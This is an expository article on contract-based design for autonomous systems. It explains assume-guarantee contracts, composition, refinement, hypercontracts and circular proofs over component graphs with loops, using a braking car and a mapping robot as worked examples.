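# Contracts and component graphs for autonomous systems whose proofs survive component replacement

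## What are contracts, component graphs and component replacement?

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, an inspection drone or a warehouse robot, is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them with little or no human control. Its parts change on different schedules. A car may keep the same brakes for life, while its makers repeatedly retrain the software that interprets its camera images. Contract-based design, which comes from conventional software and hardware, specifies the parts so that engineers can reason about the whole system without looking inside each one. For each part, they write down what it needs from its surroundings and what it delivers when those needs are met. They then derive the safety of the whole system from these statements and the plan of how the parts connect. The approach appeals to builders of autonomous systems because they might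 be able to replace one part and keep most of a safety proof that took a lot of work.

### A car that stops for an obstacle

A car approaches a stationary obstacle in its lane. Camera software estimates the distance to the obstacle, a brake controller issues a brake command once the estimate falls below a threshold, and the brakes slow the car. The camera software, the controller and the brakes are components, which are parts of a system with declared inputs and outputs. The component graph is a diagram of the system, with components as nodes and the signals between them as edges. This car's graph is a simple row, with the distance estimate going from the camera software to the controller and the brake command going from the controller to the brakes. The road, the weather and the obstacle are outside the graph.

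A component can contain its own graph of components. In *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, Cimatti and Tonetta (2014) use the example of an aircraft wheel-braking system in which an electronic control unit feeds a hydraulic unit. The control unit contains two copies of the same computer and a switch that selects the backup when the primary fails. Engineers can attach contracts at each level.

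A trace is a record of the values of all the system's signals over one run. For the braking car, it would include the true distance to the obstacle, the camera's estimate, the brake command and the deceleration, from the first sight of the obstacle until the car stops. Some signals vary smoothly, like speed, and others jump, like a command switching from off to on. A system property is a statement about the whole system, such as "the car never comes within 1 m of the obstacle". Anyone with a complete trace can check whether the property held on that run.

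A contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component's behavior. A component satisfies its contract if it keeps the guarantee on every trace on which the assumption holds. The camera's contract might assume daylight, a clean lens and an obstacle in view, and guarantee that the estimated distance differs from the true distance by no more than a stated margin. The controller's contract would assume an estimate of that accuracy and guarantee a full brake command before the true distance becomes too short. The brakes' contract would assume a dry road and a command that arrives intact, and guarantee a minimum deceleration after a short delay.

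A contract's assumption states when the component must keep its guarantee, and does not constrain the outside world. Abadi and Lamport (1993) illustrate this in *Composing Specifications* with a keyboard whose designer assumes that the user never presses two keys at once. The user can still do so, but the keyboard then need not behave properly. Similarly, a camera that outputs nonsense in fog still satisfies a contract that assumes clear air. Somebody therefore has to show that each assumption holds where the component will work. The camera's guarantee is enough to show this for the controller. Nothing inside the car can keep fog away, so clear air has to become an assumption of the system as a whole. The wheel-braking system's top-level contract also depends on such assumptions: the delay between pedal and brake is at most 10 time units, provided that the two pedal signals always agree and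 that no more than one fault ever occurs. Cimatti and Tonetta count a design as incorrect if a component's surroundings can break its assumption.

Much of the practical benefit of contracts may come from writing the assumptions down. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) observe that designers routinely rely on unstated beliefs about the rest of the system, which nobody can check against the facts. They identify incomplete descriptions of a part's operating conditions as a recurrent cause of costly rework between manufacturers and suppliers. Such descriptions may omit, for instance, failure rates or interference through shared resources.

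The camera software in a modern car is usually a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) analyses a system similar to the braking car. It has a braking system, a vehicle (which for simplicity includes the environment) and a neural network that classifies traffic lights from camera images. The system property is that the car stops within three seconds of a red light. The paper explains that the network makes verification harder because a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million different values, and there is no agreed formal definition of what it means to classify all of them correctly.

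### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a contract began with single programs that run from start to finish. In the logic that Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed in the late 1960s, a precondition states what must hold when a program starts, and a postcondition states what will hold when it ends. Bertrand Meyer later turned such pairs into a working method for object-oriented software called "design by contract". Programs that run side by side need more, because they affect each other. Abadi and Lamport point out that if one program reads a shared register while another is still writing to it, it can get a meaningless value. The remedy is an assumption about how the other program behaves throughout the run, which a precondition alone cannot express. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published an early rule for this assume-guarantee reasoning in 1981, for processes that exchange messages.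 Cliff Jones gave one for programs with shared memory in 1983, and Amir Pnueli's more general rule of 1985 also covered guarantees that something will eventually happen. Cars and aircraft combine software with physical motion. According to *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023), Benveniste and others introduced contracts for such mixed systems in 2008, drawing on all of this earlier work. In a 2018 monograph, Benveniste and colleagues then derived the various contract theories from one abstract notion of a contract.

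### What a proof covers, and what a test covers

In this field, a proof shows that every trace of a model has a given property. The model is a mathematical description of the components and their surroundings. For the braking car, it would allow any starting speed up to a limit, any camera error within the margin and any deceleration above the minimum, so the proof has to cover infinitely many traces. Engineers use theorem provers for this, or model checkers, which are programs that exhaustively explore a model's possible states.

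Such a proof can only cover properties that each trace passes or fails by itself. Abadi and Lamport give response times as an example. A specification can require the average response time within any one long trace to stay below a millisecond, because that trace alone is enough to check it, but it cannot require this of the average over all possible traces. Likewise, "fewer than one in a million drives ends in a collision" is not such a property, because no single drive makes it true or false.

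Testing covers a finite number of runs, in simulation, on a closed track or on the road, and it is hard to know what those runs imply about all the others. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries about how they test automated driving. The interviewees used mileage targets, scenario coverage, certification results and engineering experience to decide when to stop testing, but none reported an established method for telling when the scenarios were complete or realistic enough. The sample is small, and seven of the nine were recruited through existing contacts. However, more test runs would not by themselves solve the problem they describe, because conclusions about untested runs would still have to be inferred from a finite number of tested ones.

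Testers usually generalize from the cases they run by assuming that a system behaves regularly. One such assumption is that a car that stops safely from a high speed also stops safely from each lower speed it passed through while braking. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked this on eight openly available autopilots and found that it failed for seven. When the Apollo autopilot began braking at 27.5 m/s, it needed 26.0 m more to stop than it had needed after slowing to that speed from 30 m/s. Autoware needed 22.1 m more. Testers also run the hardest cases and infer that the system will pass the easier ones. All four of the autopilots that use a neural network from end to end sometimes failed an easier case after passing a harder one, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests in the affected scenarios. Among the four autopilots with separate modules, only Apollo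 did so. These figures may not carry over to commercial fleets, but they show that a safe stop in a test can be weak evidence even about stops from lower speeds on the same braking curve.

A proof covers every run of the model, but the model may be wrong about the car. Tests on the real machine can expose such errors. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for capturing space debris whose requirements appeared satisfied in simulation but ran into the limits of the physical hardware. An argument can also combine proofs and tests. A team may prove that the car stops in time if the camera keeps its contract, but have only tests to show that the camera does. The conditional proof remains valid, but confidence in the actual car can be no higher than confidence in the camera tests.

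### Why replacement is a problem, and four ways to replace a part

Suppose a team has proved the braking car safe by monolithic verification, which means proving or testing the system as a whole rather than component by component. The proof then depends on the exact numerical weights of the camera's neural network. When the team retrains the network on winter images, the weights change and the old proof no longer applies to the car. The controller and the brakes have not changed, but the team has no way to reuse the part of the proof about them.

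Farrell and colleagues report that workshop participants regard change during a system's life as a general obstacle, because it can invalidate earlier verification results and limit how much of the work engineers can reuse. Their report calls for designs that engineers can verify piece by piece. A network can also change without retraining. One engineer whom Song and colleagues interviewed said that a network may behave differently after a team converts and compresses it to fit the vehicle's computer, so the team has to repeat its simulation tests. For the purposes of a proof, the converted network is a replacement component, even if nobody meant to alter its behaviour.

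Contracts divide the argument into two parts. The first shows that each component satisfies its contract. The second shows that the contracts and the wiring together imply the system property, and it does not depend on the network's weights or the controller's code. If the camera's network is retrained, only the check of the camera against its contract should need repeating. Cimatti and Tonetta state that the proof about the contracts holds for any implementations that satisfy them. Păsăreanu and colleagues use the same division for their traffic-light car because they think verifying the whole system at once is likely intractable. How much work the division saves depends on the work needed to check the camera alone, which can be substantial for a neural network.

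How much of the proof a team can keep also depends on what it replaces. In the simplest case, the implementation changes but the contract stays the same, so the retrained network still has to meet the old error margin under the old weather conditions. A change of supplier works the same way. In an example from Incer and colleagues, a company builds one component itself and gives the contract for the other to an outside firm. If the delivered part satisfies the contract, the company knows the two will work together as specified, and it could later give the same contract to a different firm.

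Sometimes the replacement comes with a stronger contract. A new camera might work at dusk as well as in daylight and keep its error within a smaller margin. The new contract is called a refinement of the old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Incer and colleagues describe a refinement as a specification that is harder to meet. Better average performance is not enough, because a network with a lower average error than its predecessor may still make a larger error on its worst images and so fail to meet even the old guarantee.

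Many upgrades instead come with a contract that is neither stronger nor weaker than the old one. For example, the new network might halve the error margin but work only with a dry lens, while the old one also worked in rain. Whether the car is still safe then depends on what the other contracts require and where the car will drive, so the team has to recheck the part of the safety argument that combines the contracts. The evidence that the controller and the brakes satisfy their own contracts is still valid.

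Finally, a team may change the wiring and leave every existing component as it was. It might add a radar and a unit that merges the two distance readings, or connect the controller to a different sensor. Cimatti and Tonetta left such connections out of an earlier version of their framework by treating every signal name as global, but revised it because the connections are fundamental to the proof. In the braking car, for example, if a technician connects the controller to a cheaper parking sensor, the camera and controller still satisfy their contracts, but the camera's guarantee no longer supports the controller's assumption. A single network that turns images directly into brake commands changes the graph even more, because it removes the distance estimate and every contract that mentioned it.

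## How do component contracts add up to a proof about the whole system?

For the braking car, the step from the contracts and the wiring to the system property rests mostly on the mathematics of sets.

The set of all conceivable traces of the car includes absurd ones, such as those in which the camera reports 500 m for an obstacle 5 m away. A property is the subset of these traces that have it. A component is also a subset, containing the traces on which its own signals behave as the component makes them behave, whatever the other signals do. Two components working together can only produce traces that are possible for both, so connecting them means taking the intersection of their sets. Cimatti and Tonetta treat the wiring as one more set in this intersection, containing the traces on which connected signals agree.

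### Satisfaction, saturation and refinement

Let A be the set of traces on which a contract's assumption holds, and G the set on which its guarantee holds. A component M satisfies the contract (A, G) if every trace of M that lies in A also lies in G. In symbols, with ∩ for intersection and ⊆ for "is contained in":

M ∩ A ⊆ G

Traces outside A do not affect this condition, so adding them all to G does not change which components satisfy the contract. The resulting contract is called saturated, and a component satisfies it exactly when M ⊆ G.

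Saturation removes differences that come only from wording. Suppose two engineers each write a contract for the camera, and both assume daylight. One guarantees an error of at most 2 m at all times, the other only in daylight. The two guarantees are different sets, but the same cameras satisfy both contracts, and the saturated forms are identical. Requirements in SysML v2, a modelling language for engineered systems, are already saturated contracts. As *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) points out, the language defines a requirement as an implication: if all the assumed constraints are true, all the required constraints must be true.

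A component can make an error without breaking its contract if its assumption becomes false later in the run. Suppose the camera's distance estimate is off by 10 m in clear air, and fog rolls in five seconds later. The assumption "clear air throughout the run" is false on this trace, so the trace lies outside A and the camera has not broken its contract. This does little harm to a proof, because the proof also covers the runs in which the fog never comes. It matters more when engineers want to know which component caused a failure in a test. Damera and colleagues, who test a controller for a simulated warehouse robot, therefore count a failure against a component if its assumption held at every sampling instant up to and including the one that decided the failure. Under this rule, the camera's error counts against it even though fog comes later.

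A saturated contract C′ = (A′, G′) refines C = (A, G) when

A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G

These two conditions express "assumes no more and guarantees no less" in symbols. Every component M that satisfies C′ also satisfies C, because M ⊆ G′ and G′ ⊆ G give M ⊆ G. Damera and colleagues warn that specialization, a similar-looking relation in SysML v2, is not refinement, because a specialized requirement may add assumptions.

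### Connecting two components

Let the camera have the contract (A₁, G₁) and the controller (A₂, G₂), both saturated. The contract for the pair should follow from these two alone. Incer and colleagues define it by three conditions that go back to Abadi and Lamport. First, any camera and controller that satisfy their own contracts must together satisfy the pair's contract. Second, in any surroundings that meet the pair's assumption, a camera that satisfies its contract must ensure that the controller's assumption holds. The third condition is the same as the second with the camera and the controller exchanged. The composition is the strongest contract that meets all three, and it has a simple formula, in which ∪ stands for union and ¬ for "all traces outside":

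G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined guarantee is that both components keep their own guarantees. The second part of the assumption consists of the traces on which at least one component breaks its guarantee. The surroundings do not have to rule out these traces, because components that satisfy their contracts never produce them.

Suppose the camera assumes only daylight and the controller assumes only accurate readings. Then A₁ ∩ A₂ contains the traces with daylight and accurate readings. If this were the whole assumption, anyone using the pair would have to ensure accurate readings from outside, even though the camera is supposed to supply them. The second part adds the daylight traces with an inaccurate reading, because the camera breaks its guarantee on those traces. Every daylight trace then meets the assumption, so the surroundings only have to provide daylight.

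The formula follows from the three conditions. The second condition requires every trace in both A and G₁ to lie in A₂, so A can contain at most A₂ ∪ ¬G₁. The third likewise limits A to A₁ ∪ ¬G₂. The strongest contract has the largest possible assumption, which is the intersection of these two sets. Because the contracts are saturated, ¬G₁ lies inside A₁ and ¬G₂ inside A₂, so expanding the intersection gives the formula above. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), which deals with contracts in a restricted temporal logic, gives a version for unsaturated contracts in which the second part is (A₁ ∩ ¬G₁) ∪ (A₂ ∩ ¬G₂). A violation of a component's guarantee then counts only on traces that satisfy that component's assumption.

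The main reason to define composition this way is that it preserves refinement. If C₁′ refines C₁, then the composition of C₁′ with C₂ refines the composition of C₁ with C₂.

1. The new guarantee G₁′ ∩ G₂ is contained in the old one, G₁ ∩ G₂, because G₁′ ⊆ G₁.
2. A₁′ ∩ A₂ contains A₁ ∩ A₂, because A₁′ ⊇ A₁.
3. By step 1, ¬(G₁′ ∩ G₂) contains ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).
4. By steps 2 and 3, the new assumption contains the old one. The new composition therefore refines the old composition.

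If the old composition refined the system contract, the new one does too, because a subset of a subset is a subset. Repeating these steps covers a change to C₂ as well. A related operation, the quotient, computes a contract for a missing component from the system contract and the other components' contracts.

The algebra predates its use for cars and aircraft. In *The Quotient in Preorder Theories*, Íncer Romeo, Villa and colleagues (2020) credit it to Negulescu, who developed it for concurrent programs under the name "process spaces".

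### Several contracts for one component

Different teams often write different contracts for the same component. One team might specify the camera's accuracy, assuming daylight and guaranteeing an error of at most 2 m. Another might specify its timing, assuming a cool processor and guaranteeing a reading every 0.1 s. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) included an operation for joining such concerns in an early version of the theory. It is called conjunction:

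(A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂)

A component satisfies the conjunction exactly when it satisfies both contracts. The conjunction's assumption is the union of the two assumptions, so it includes traces on which only one of them holds. On those traces, only that contract's guarantee constrains the camera, because the guarantees are saturated. In daylight the readings must be accurate even if the processor is hot, and with a cool processor they must arrive on time even at night.

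An alternative called merging uses A₁ ∩ A₂ as the assumption and requires both guarantees only when both assumptions hold. With a hot processor in daylight, conjunction still requires accurate readings, while merging requires nothing. Every component that satisfies the conjunction also satisfies the merged contract, but the reverse is not true. Merging is therefore riskier if another component relies on one guarantee while only that guarantee's assumption holds.

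### The braking car in numbers

The braking car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, and its brakes slow it at 8 m/s². It needs v²/(2b) = 400/16 = 25 m to stop, where v is the speed and b is the deceleration. The controller brakes fully as soon as the camera reports a distance of 30 m or less. For simplicity, readings and brake commands take effect without delay.

| | Assumption | Guarantee |
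|---|---|---|
| Camera software | Daylight, clean lens, obstacle in view | A reading every 0.1 s, within 2 m of the true distance |
| Controller | Readings with that accuracy and timing, first reading above 30 m, speed at most 20 m/s | Full brake command before the true distance falls to 26 m, held until the car stops |
| Brakes | Dry road, command arrives intact | Deceleration of at least 8 m/s² from the full brake command until the car stops |
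| Whole car | Daylight, clean lens, dry road, stationary obstacle in view and more than 32 m away at the first reading, speed at most 20 m/s | The car never comes within 1 m of the obstacle |

The controller's guarantee is about the true distance, but the controller receives only the camera's reading, so we need to show that braking at a reported 30 m is enough. At the last reading above 30 m, the true distance is more than 28 m, because the camera overstates the distance by at most 2 m. The car travels at most another 2 m before the next reading 0.1 s later, so the true distance is still more than 26 m. This reading is 30 m or less, so the controller brakes. The car stops within 25 m, more than 1 m from the obstacle.

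This argument uses the last reading above 30 m, so there must be at least one. If the camera first detected the obstacle at 20 m, the car would brake immediately and still hit it. The system contract therefore requires the true distance at the first reading to be more than 32 m, so that the reported distance is above 30 m even if the camera understates it by 2 m.

For a braking threshold T, a camera error of at most e and a time τ between readings, the same reasoning gives

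clearance > T − e − vτ − v²/2b = 30 − 2 − 2 − 25 = 1 m

The formula shows how much each contract contributes. A camera error of up to 2.5 m would lower the guaranteed clearance to 0.5 m, and the proof of the system property would fail unless the controller braked at 30.5 m or earlier. A brake delay of 0.05 s would eliminate the entire metre of clearance. The dry road matters even more, because on a wet road with a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car would need about 33 m to stop. If it began to brake 26 m away, it would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s even though every component had satisfied its contract.

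### The two obligations for a hierarchy

A design usually starts with a system contract (A, G) and divides the work among components with contracts (A₁, G₁) to (Aₙ, Gₙ). In *Contracts for BIP* (2007), Graf and Quinton list two things to prove:

- A ∩ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ ⊆ G. Under the system assumption, the components' guarantees imply the system guarantee.
- A ∩ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ ⊆ Aᵢ for every component i. Under the system assumption, the components' guarantees also imply each component's assumption.

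For saturated contracts, the two obligations both hold exactly when the composition of the component contracts refines the system contract. An engineer can therefore check the obligations without computing the composition. In *Contract-Based Reasoning for Component Systems with Complex Interactions*, Quinton, Graf and Passerone (2010) recommend this because some frameworks have no general way to compose contracts.

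For the braking car, the second obligation is easiest to prove by following the signals. The system assumption includes daylight, a clean lens and a visible obstacle, so the camera's assumption holds and its readings are guaranteed to be accurate and on time. Those readings, together with the starting distance and speed limit from the system assumption, establish the controller's assumption. The controller then issues the brake command, the wiring delivers it intact, and the road is dry, so the brakes' assumption holds. Given all three guarantees, the first obligation reduces to the calculation that 26 m minus 25 m leaves 1 m.

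The second obligation prevents a proof from using a guarantee that does not apply. Suppose someone deletes daylight from the system assumption. The calculation still seems to work with the camera's 2 m guarantee, but at night the camera's contract allows any reading. Checking the camera's assumption reveals that the system no longer assumes the daylight the camera needs.

If the guarantees are saturated, the first obligation also fails in this example, because the saturated camera guarantee includes night-time traces with wild readings and a collision. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, prove a general result of this kind for networks in which each part has its own local requirement and makes assumptions only about its neighbours. If the saturated contracts ensure all the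 local requirements, every part's assumption holds too. Checking the second obligation separately is still useful, because it shows which assumption is missing.

Cimatti and Tonetta prove that their version of the obligations is necessary as well as sufficient. If an obligation fails, there are components that all satisfy their contracts but together break the system contract or a neighbour's assumption. The actual car may still be safe even though its safety no longer follows from the contracts, perhaps because its camera is better than its contract requires.

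In their wheel-braking system, the contract about the delay between pedal and brake depends on two contracts for the control unit and one for the hydraulic unit. This creates four proof obligations, one for the system guarantee and one for each of the three lower assumptions. The same step is repeated inside the control unit. Graf and Quinton note that each check involves all the components at one level of the hierarchy, so the savings come from having several levels.

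The argument for the car begins with a component whose assumption follows from the system assumption alone, and every later step uses only guarantees already established. If two components each rely on the other's guarantee, neither can come first. Quinton and colleagues warn that in such cases the two obligations, stated with unsaturated guarantees, are not in general a sound proof rule.

Most of these sets are infinite, so programs can't list them and work with formulas instead. *Pacti* (2023), which presents a software tool for contracts, observes that the standard set definitions are not suited to implementation. Damera and colleagues use signal temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the distance stays above 1 m for the next ten seconds". Composing two contracts requires only "and", "or" and "not", so the result is another contract in the same logic. To check an obligation,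 Cimatti and Tonetta have a solver search for a trace that satisfies the left-hand side and violates the right-hand side. An algorithm can always settle the question for simple step-by-step traces, but no algorithm can do so in every case for traces with real-valued time or continuous motion. They report that incomplete methods still work well in practice. Kastenbaum and colleagues applied mechanical checking to some of the theory behind these checks by formalizing a contract theory that builds on the work of Benveniste and colleagues. They used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

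### Secrecy, averages and hypercontracts

Because these contracts apply to each trace separately, removing traces from a component can never turn a pass into a failure. A limit on the average over all runs lacks this property. Suppose the average duration must be below 1 s, and a component has two possible runs, which take 0.5 s and 1.3 s. The average is 0.9 s, which passes, but removing the faster run raises it to 1.3 s, which fails. A set of permitted traces can't express this limit, because it would have to include the 1.3 s run for the first result and exclude it for the second.

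Secrecy raises a different difficulty because showing a leak requires comparing two runs. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) describes a device with a secret input, a public input and an output. When a user without privileges operates it, the output may depend only on the public input, a requirement known as non-interference. Two runs with the same public input but different secrets and different outputs demonstrate a leak. Suppose every signal is a single bit and the device copies the secret to the output. Each of its traces could also have come from one of two harmless devices, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. Because a trace contract checks each trace separately, any such contract that rules out the copying device must also rule out at least one of the harmless devices.

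Hypercontracts avoid this limit by specifying which sets of traces are acceptable. Since a component is a set of traces, this specifies which components are permitted. Non-interference, for example, is the collection of all devices whose output is a function of the public input. A hypercontract pairs a collection of permitted environments with a requirement on the component and its environment together. A component satisfies the hypercontract if the requirement holds in every permitted environment. Refinement has the same meaning as before, and composition follows from the same three conditions.

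With these definitions, Incer and colleagues prove secrecy for a system whose parts would not be secure on their own. One component outputs the correct function of the public input when the secret is zero, and another does so when the secret is not zero. In the other case, each component's output is unrestricted and could leak the secret. A third component, whose contract does not specify the function, reads the secret and forwards whichever output is correct. The final output is therefore the same function of the public input, whatever the secret is.

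The extra expressive power makes the contracts harder to write down and compute with. Incer and colleagues give a finite description for some requirements that a component still meets after any of its traces are removed, by listing the largest permitted components. For non-interference with one-bit signals, the list has four components, whose outputs are always 0, always 1, equal to the public bit, and opposite to it. With an eight-bit public input and a one-bit output, the list has 2²⁵⁶ entries, so any practical method has to use formulas instead. Composing two lists can also produce a list as long as the product of their lengths. Removing traces can make a component violate a limit on average response time, so this requirement cannot take the list form and needs the fully general theory.

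## What changes when the component graph contains loops?

The proof for the braking car followed the signals from the camera to the brakes, and each component's assumption rested on guarantees already established. Many systems can't be proved in this order because their signals form loops, so no component comes first. Suppose hard braking makes the car's nose dip, which tilts the camera. The braking then affects the accuracy of the readings it depends on. A proof in which the camera and the controller each rely on the other's guarantee uses circular reasoning. Such proofs can be valid, but they need extra conditions, mostly about timing.

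### Graphs without loops

If a component graph has no loops, engineers can list its components in a topological order, in which every signal runs from an earlier component to a later one. A graph can have several such orders. *Contract composition for dynamical control systems* (Sharf, Besselink and Johansson, 2024) shows a graph of seven components with 11 possible orders.

A component's assumption must follow from only the system assumption and the guarantees of the components upstream of it, which are called backward-reachable because following the edges backwards leads to them. The proof is an induction along the topological order. The first component has nothing upstream, so its assumption has to follow from the system assumption alone, and its guarantee then holds. Each later component's assumption holds because everything upstream of it comes earlier in the order, so the guarantees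 it needs have already been proved. This works however the wiring branches and merges, for instance when a camera and a radar both feed a unit that combines their readings.

Sharf and colleagues automate these checks for contracts made of linear inequalities over current signal values and a fixed number of past ones, such as "the speed changes by at most 2 m/s between steps." Each check becomes a linear program, an optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently. For each component, the solver finds the largest amount by which signals can violate the component's assumption while meeting the system assumption and all the upstream guarantees. If this maximum is zero or negative, the assumption always holds. One more program checks the system guarantee the same way, so a graph with n components needs n + 1 programs.

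All the programs pass if and only if the composition of the component contracts refines the system contract. This equivalence holds under the mild condition that signals which have met the requirements so far can always continue to meet them.

### Two guarantees that depend on each other

Suppose component A has output x, component B has output y, and both outputs start at 0. A guarantees that x eventually becomes 1 if y does, and B guarantees that y eventually becomes 1 if x does. Both outputs can stay at 0 forever without either component breaking its contract, because neither assumption ever comes true. The contracts therefore don't guarantee that both outputs eventually become 1. With unsaturated guarantees, the two obligations from the previous section still seem to hold, because if x and y both become 1, each component's assumption is true.

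With "always stays 0" in place of "eventually becomes 1", A guarantees that x always stays 0 if y does, and B guarantees the reverse. As statements about whole traces, these contracts are still too weak to ensure that x and y stay 0. If both jump to 1 at step 5, both assumptions are false, so neither contract is violated.

The conclusion does follow from a step-by-step version, in which each output is 0 at a given step if the other was 0 at every earlier step. At step 0 there are no earlier steps, so both outputs are 0. If both have been 0 up to step k − 1, both are 0 at step k. By induction, both outputs are 0 at every step.

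The step-by-step version requires little more of a real component, because a real component cannot react to the future. Suppose A sets x to 1 at step 5 although y has been 0 up to and including that step. y could then stay at 0 for the rest of the run, and A would violate its whole-trace contract. A can therefore satisfy that contract only by keeping x at 0 until y changes. Sharf and colleagues prove a general version, again provided that an assumption that has held so far can continue to hold. The argument does not work for "eventually", because no finite part of a run can show that x will never become 1.

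### Loops within a single step

A condition can hold "at every earlier step" and still not hold "up to and including this step". If both components react instantly, x and y can jump to 1 together, each in response to the other. To prevent this, at least one component has to react with a delay.

Instant reactions can also produce contracts that no signals satisfy. In an example from Sharf and colleagues, one component guarantees y = d + u + 1 at every step, where d is an external disturbance, and the other guarantees u = y + 1. Substituting one equation into the other gives d = −2, but the first component assumes d lies between −1 and 1. Control engineers call a loop that closes within a single step an algebraic loop.

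Sharf and colleagues exclude algebraic loops by requiring every loop to contain at least one strictly causal edge. An edge is strictly causal if the receiver's guarantee at step k does not depend on the sender's output at step k. The loop then unrolls into an infinite sequence, y(0), u(0), y(1), u(1) and so on, in which each value depends only on earlier ones. There are still n + 1 linear programs, and they stay almost the same. When checking a component's assumption at step k, the solver may use another component's guarantee at step k only if a path without strictly causal edges leads from that component to the one being checked; otherwise, it may use the guarantee only up to step k − 1.

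Loops can also pass through the surroundings. Sharf and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car overtaking a human driver on a two-lane road. It is reasonable to assume that the human will not change lanes while the two cars are side by side, but whether they are side by side depends on the self-driving car's position. Their contracts therefore allow an assumption about the input at step k to depend on the component's outputs up to step k − 1.

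They tested the method on a column of vehicles in which each follower must stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front and drive at no more than 100 km/h. Each follower consists of a controller and a physical part that form a loop. The controller's command affects the vehicle's position and speed only at the next one-second step, which supplies the delay. All the checks passed for columns with up to 99 followers. The computation took 32 seconds for 98 components and 289 seconds for 198. The number of programs doubled, each program had about twice as many variables, and the total time rose ninefold. The proof covers distances and speeds at the one-second steps but does not directly cover what happens between them.

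Continuous time has no next step, so the usual substitute is to require that each guarantee outlast its assumption by some positive amount of time, however short.

Components that run at different times cause another complication. For each component, "at the next step" means the next time it runs, and its inputs may change several times before then. Bombardelli and Tonetta (2023), in *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces*, therefore translate each component's property into a statement about the common timeline before combining the properties. They also add the condition that a component's outputs stay constant while it is not running. Their translation covers components that stop for good, for instance after a crash. One example is an emergency braking system with a brake actuator that runs whenever a signal arrives and a watchdog program that runs periodically.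 Engineers can use the method to check whether the braking requirement still holds if the actuator stops working.

### General rules for circular proofs

Abadi and Lamport turned the induction over time into a general rule. The rule applies when every assumption is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many steps. Components may then rely on each other's guarantees if each guarantee holds at least one step longer than its assumption. A guarantee may also include a requirement that something eventually happens, but the proof cannot use that part to establish another component's assumption.

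In 1999, Kenneth McMillan extended circular reasoning to liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. His rule suits requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer", which create a separate obligation at each step. To show that A answers a request made at step t, the proof may assume that B eventually answers every request made before t. B's earlier obligations may in turn rely on still earlier ones of A, and this chain must end because there is a first step. This induction over steps doesn't work for the failed example, because "x eventually becomes 1" doesn't refer to a particular step.

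Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton (2010), in *A Contract Framework for Reasoning about Safety and Progress*, state what any theory of contracts must satisfy before engineers can reason in circles with it. Take a component K with the assumption A and the guarantee G. Suppose two things are known:

- K keeps G in surroundings that behave as A describes.
- The actual surroundings E behave as A describes when connected to something that behaves as G describes.

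Circular reasoning is sound if these two facts always imply that K keeps G when connected to E. Whether they do depends on how the theory defines "keeps", and in the failed example they do not. Once someone has proved the implication for a theory, the two obligations from the previous section are enough, even with unsaturated guarantees and loops.

Ben-Hafaiedh and colleagues then construct a theory that meets the conditions for progress as well as safety, and apply it to a protocol for sharing resources in tree-shaped networks. They describe the networks by a finite set of rules for building larger networks from smaller ones and check the contracts once for each rule, so a finite number of checks covers networks of every size.

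Patrick Maier proved in 2003 that no compositional circular rule can be both sound and complete. A rule is compositional, roughly, if none of its checks examines the components together. It is sound if it never proves anything false, and complete if it can prove everything true that it is meant to cover. An unsound rule is useless for safety, so engineers have to accept an incomplete one. A circular proof may therefore fail even when the system is safe, and the team may then have to try other contracts or verify some of the components together.

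### When errors feed on each other

In many loops, the question is how large an error can grow. Consider a robot that locates itself on a map that it draws as it moves. An error in the map shifts the estimated position, and an error in the position shifts the next landmark the robot draws. Let e₁ be the position error and e₂ the map error, both in metres and both zero at the start. Suppose the two components guarantee

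e₁(k) ≤ 0.5·e₂(k − 1) + 1

e₂(k) ≤ 0.5·e₁(k − 1) + 1

The factor 0.5 is each component's gain, the share of the other component's error that it passes on. The bounds on both errors are 1 m after one step, 1.5 m after two and 1.75 m after three. They never exceed 2 m, because if both errors are at most 2 m at one step, each is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 m at the next. The zero start matters because if both errors began at 10 m, the bounds would be 6 m, 4 m and 3 m after the first three steps and would only gradually approach 2 m.

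Now suppose a replacement for the position component has a gain of 2.5. Substituting the map's guarantee into the new one gives

e₁(k) ≤ 2.5·(0.5·e₁(k − 2) + 1) + 1 = 1.25·e₁(k − 2) + 3.5

The factor 1.25 is the product of the two gains. The bound on the position error is 3.5 m after two steps, 7.9 m after four and more than 116 m after twenty. The real error may stay small, but the contracts no longer imply any finite limit.

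With gains g₁ and g₂ and constants c₁ and c₂ in place of the two 1s, a finite limit follows if g₁g₂ is below 1:

e₁ ≤ (c₁ + g₁c₂) / (1 − g₁g₂)

Exchanging the indices gives the limit for e₂. A product below 1 keeps both errors finite, but their limits may still be too large. If the new position component had a gain of 1.5, the product would be 0.75 and the limits would be 10 m for the position error and 6 m for the map error. The limit on the map error would triple even though nobody had changed the mapping component. A robot that has to pass through a 3 m gap would need a new safety argument.

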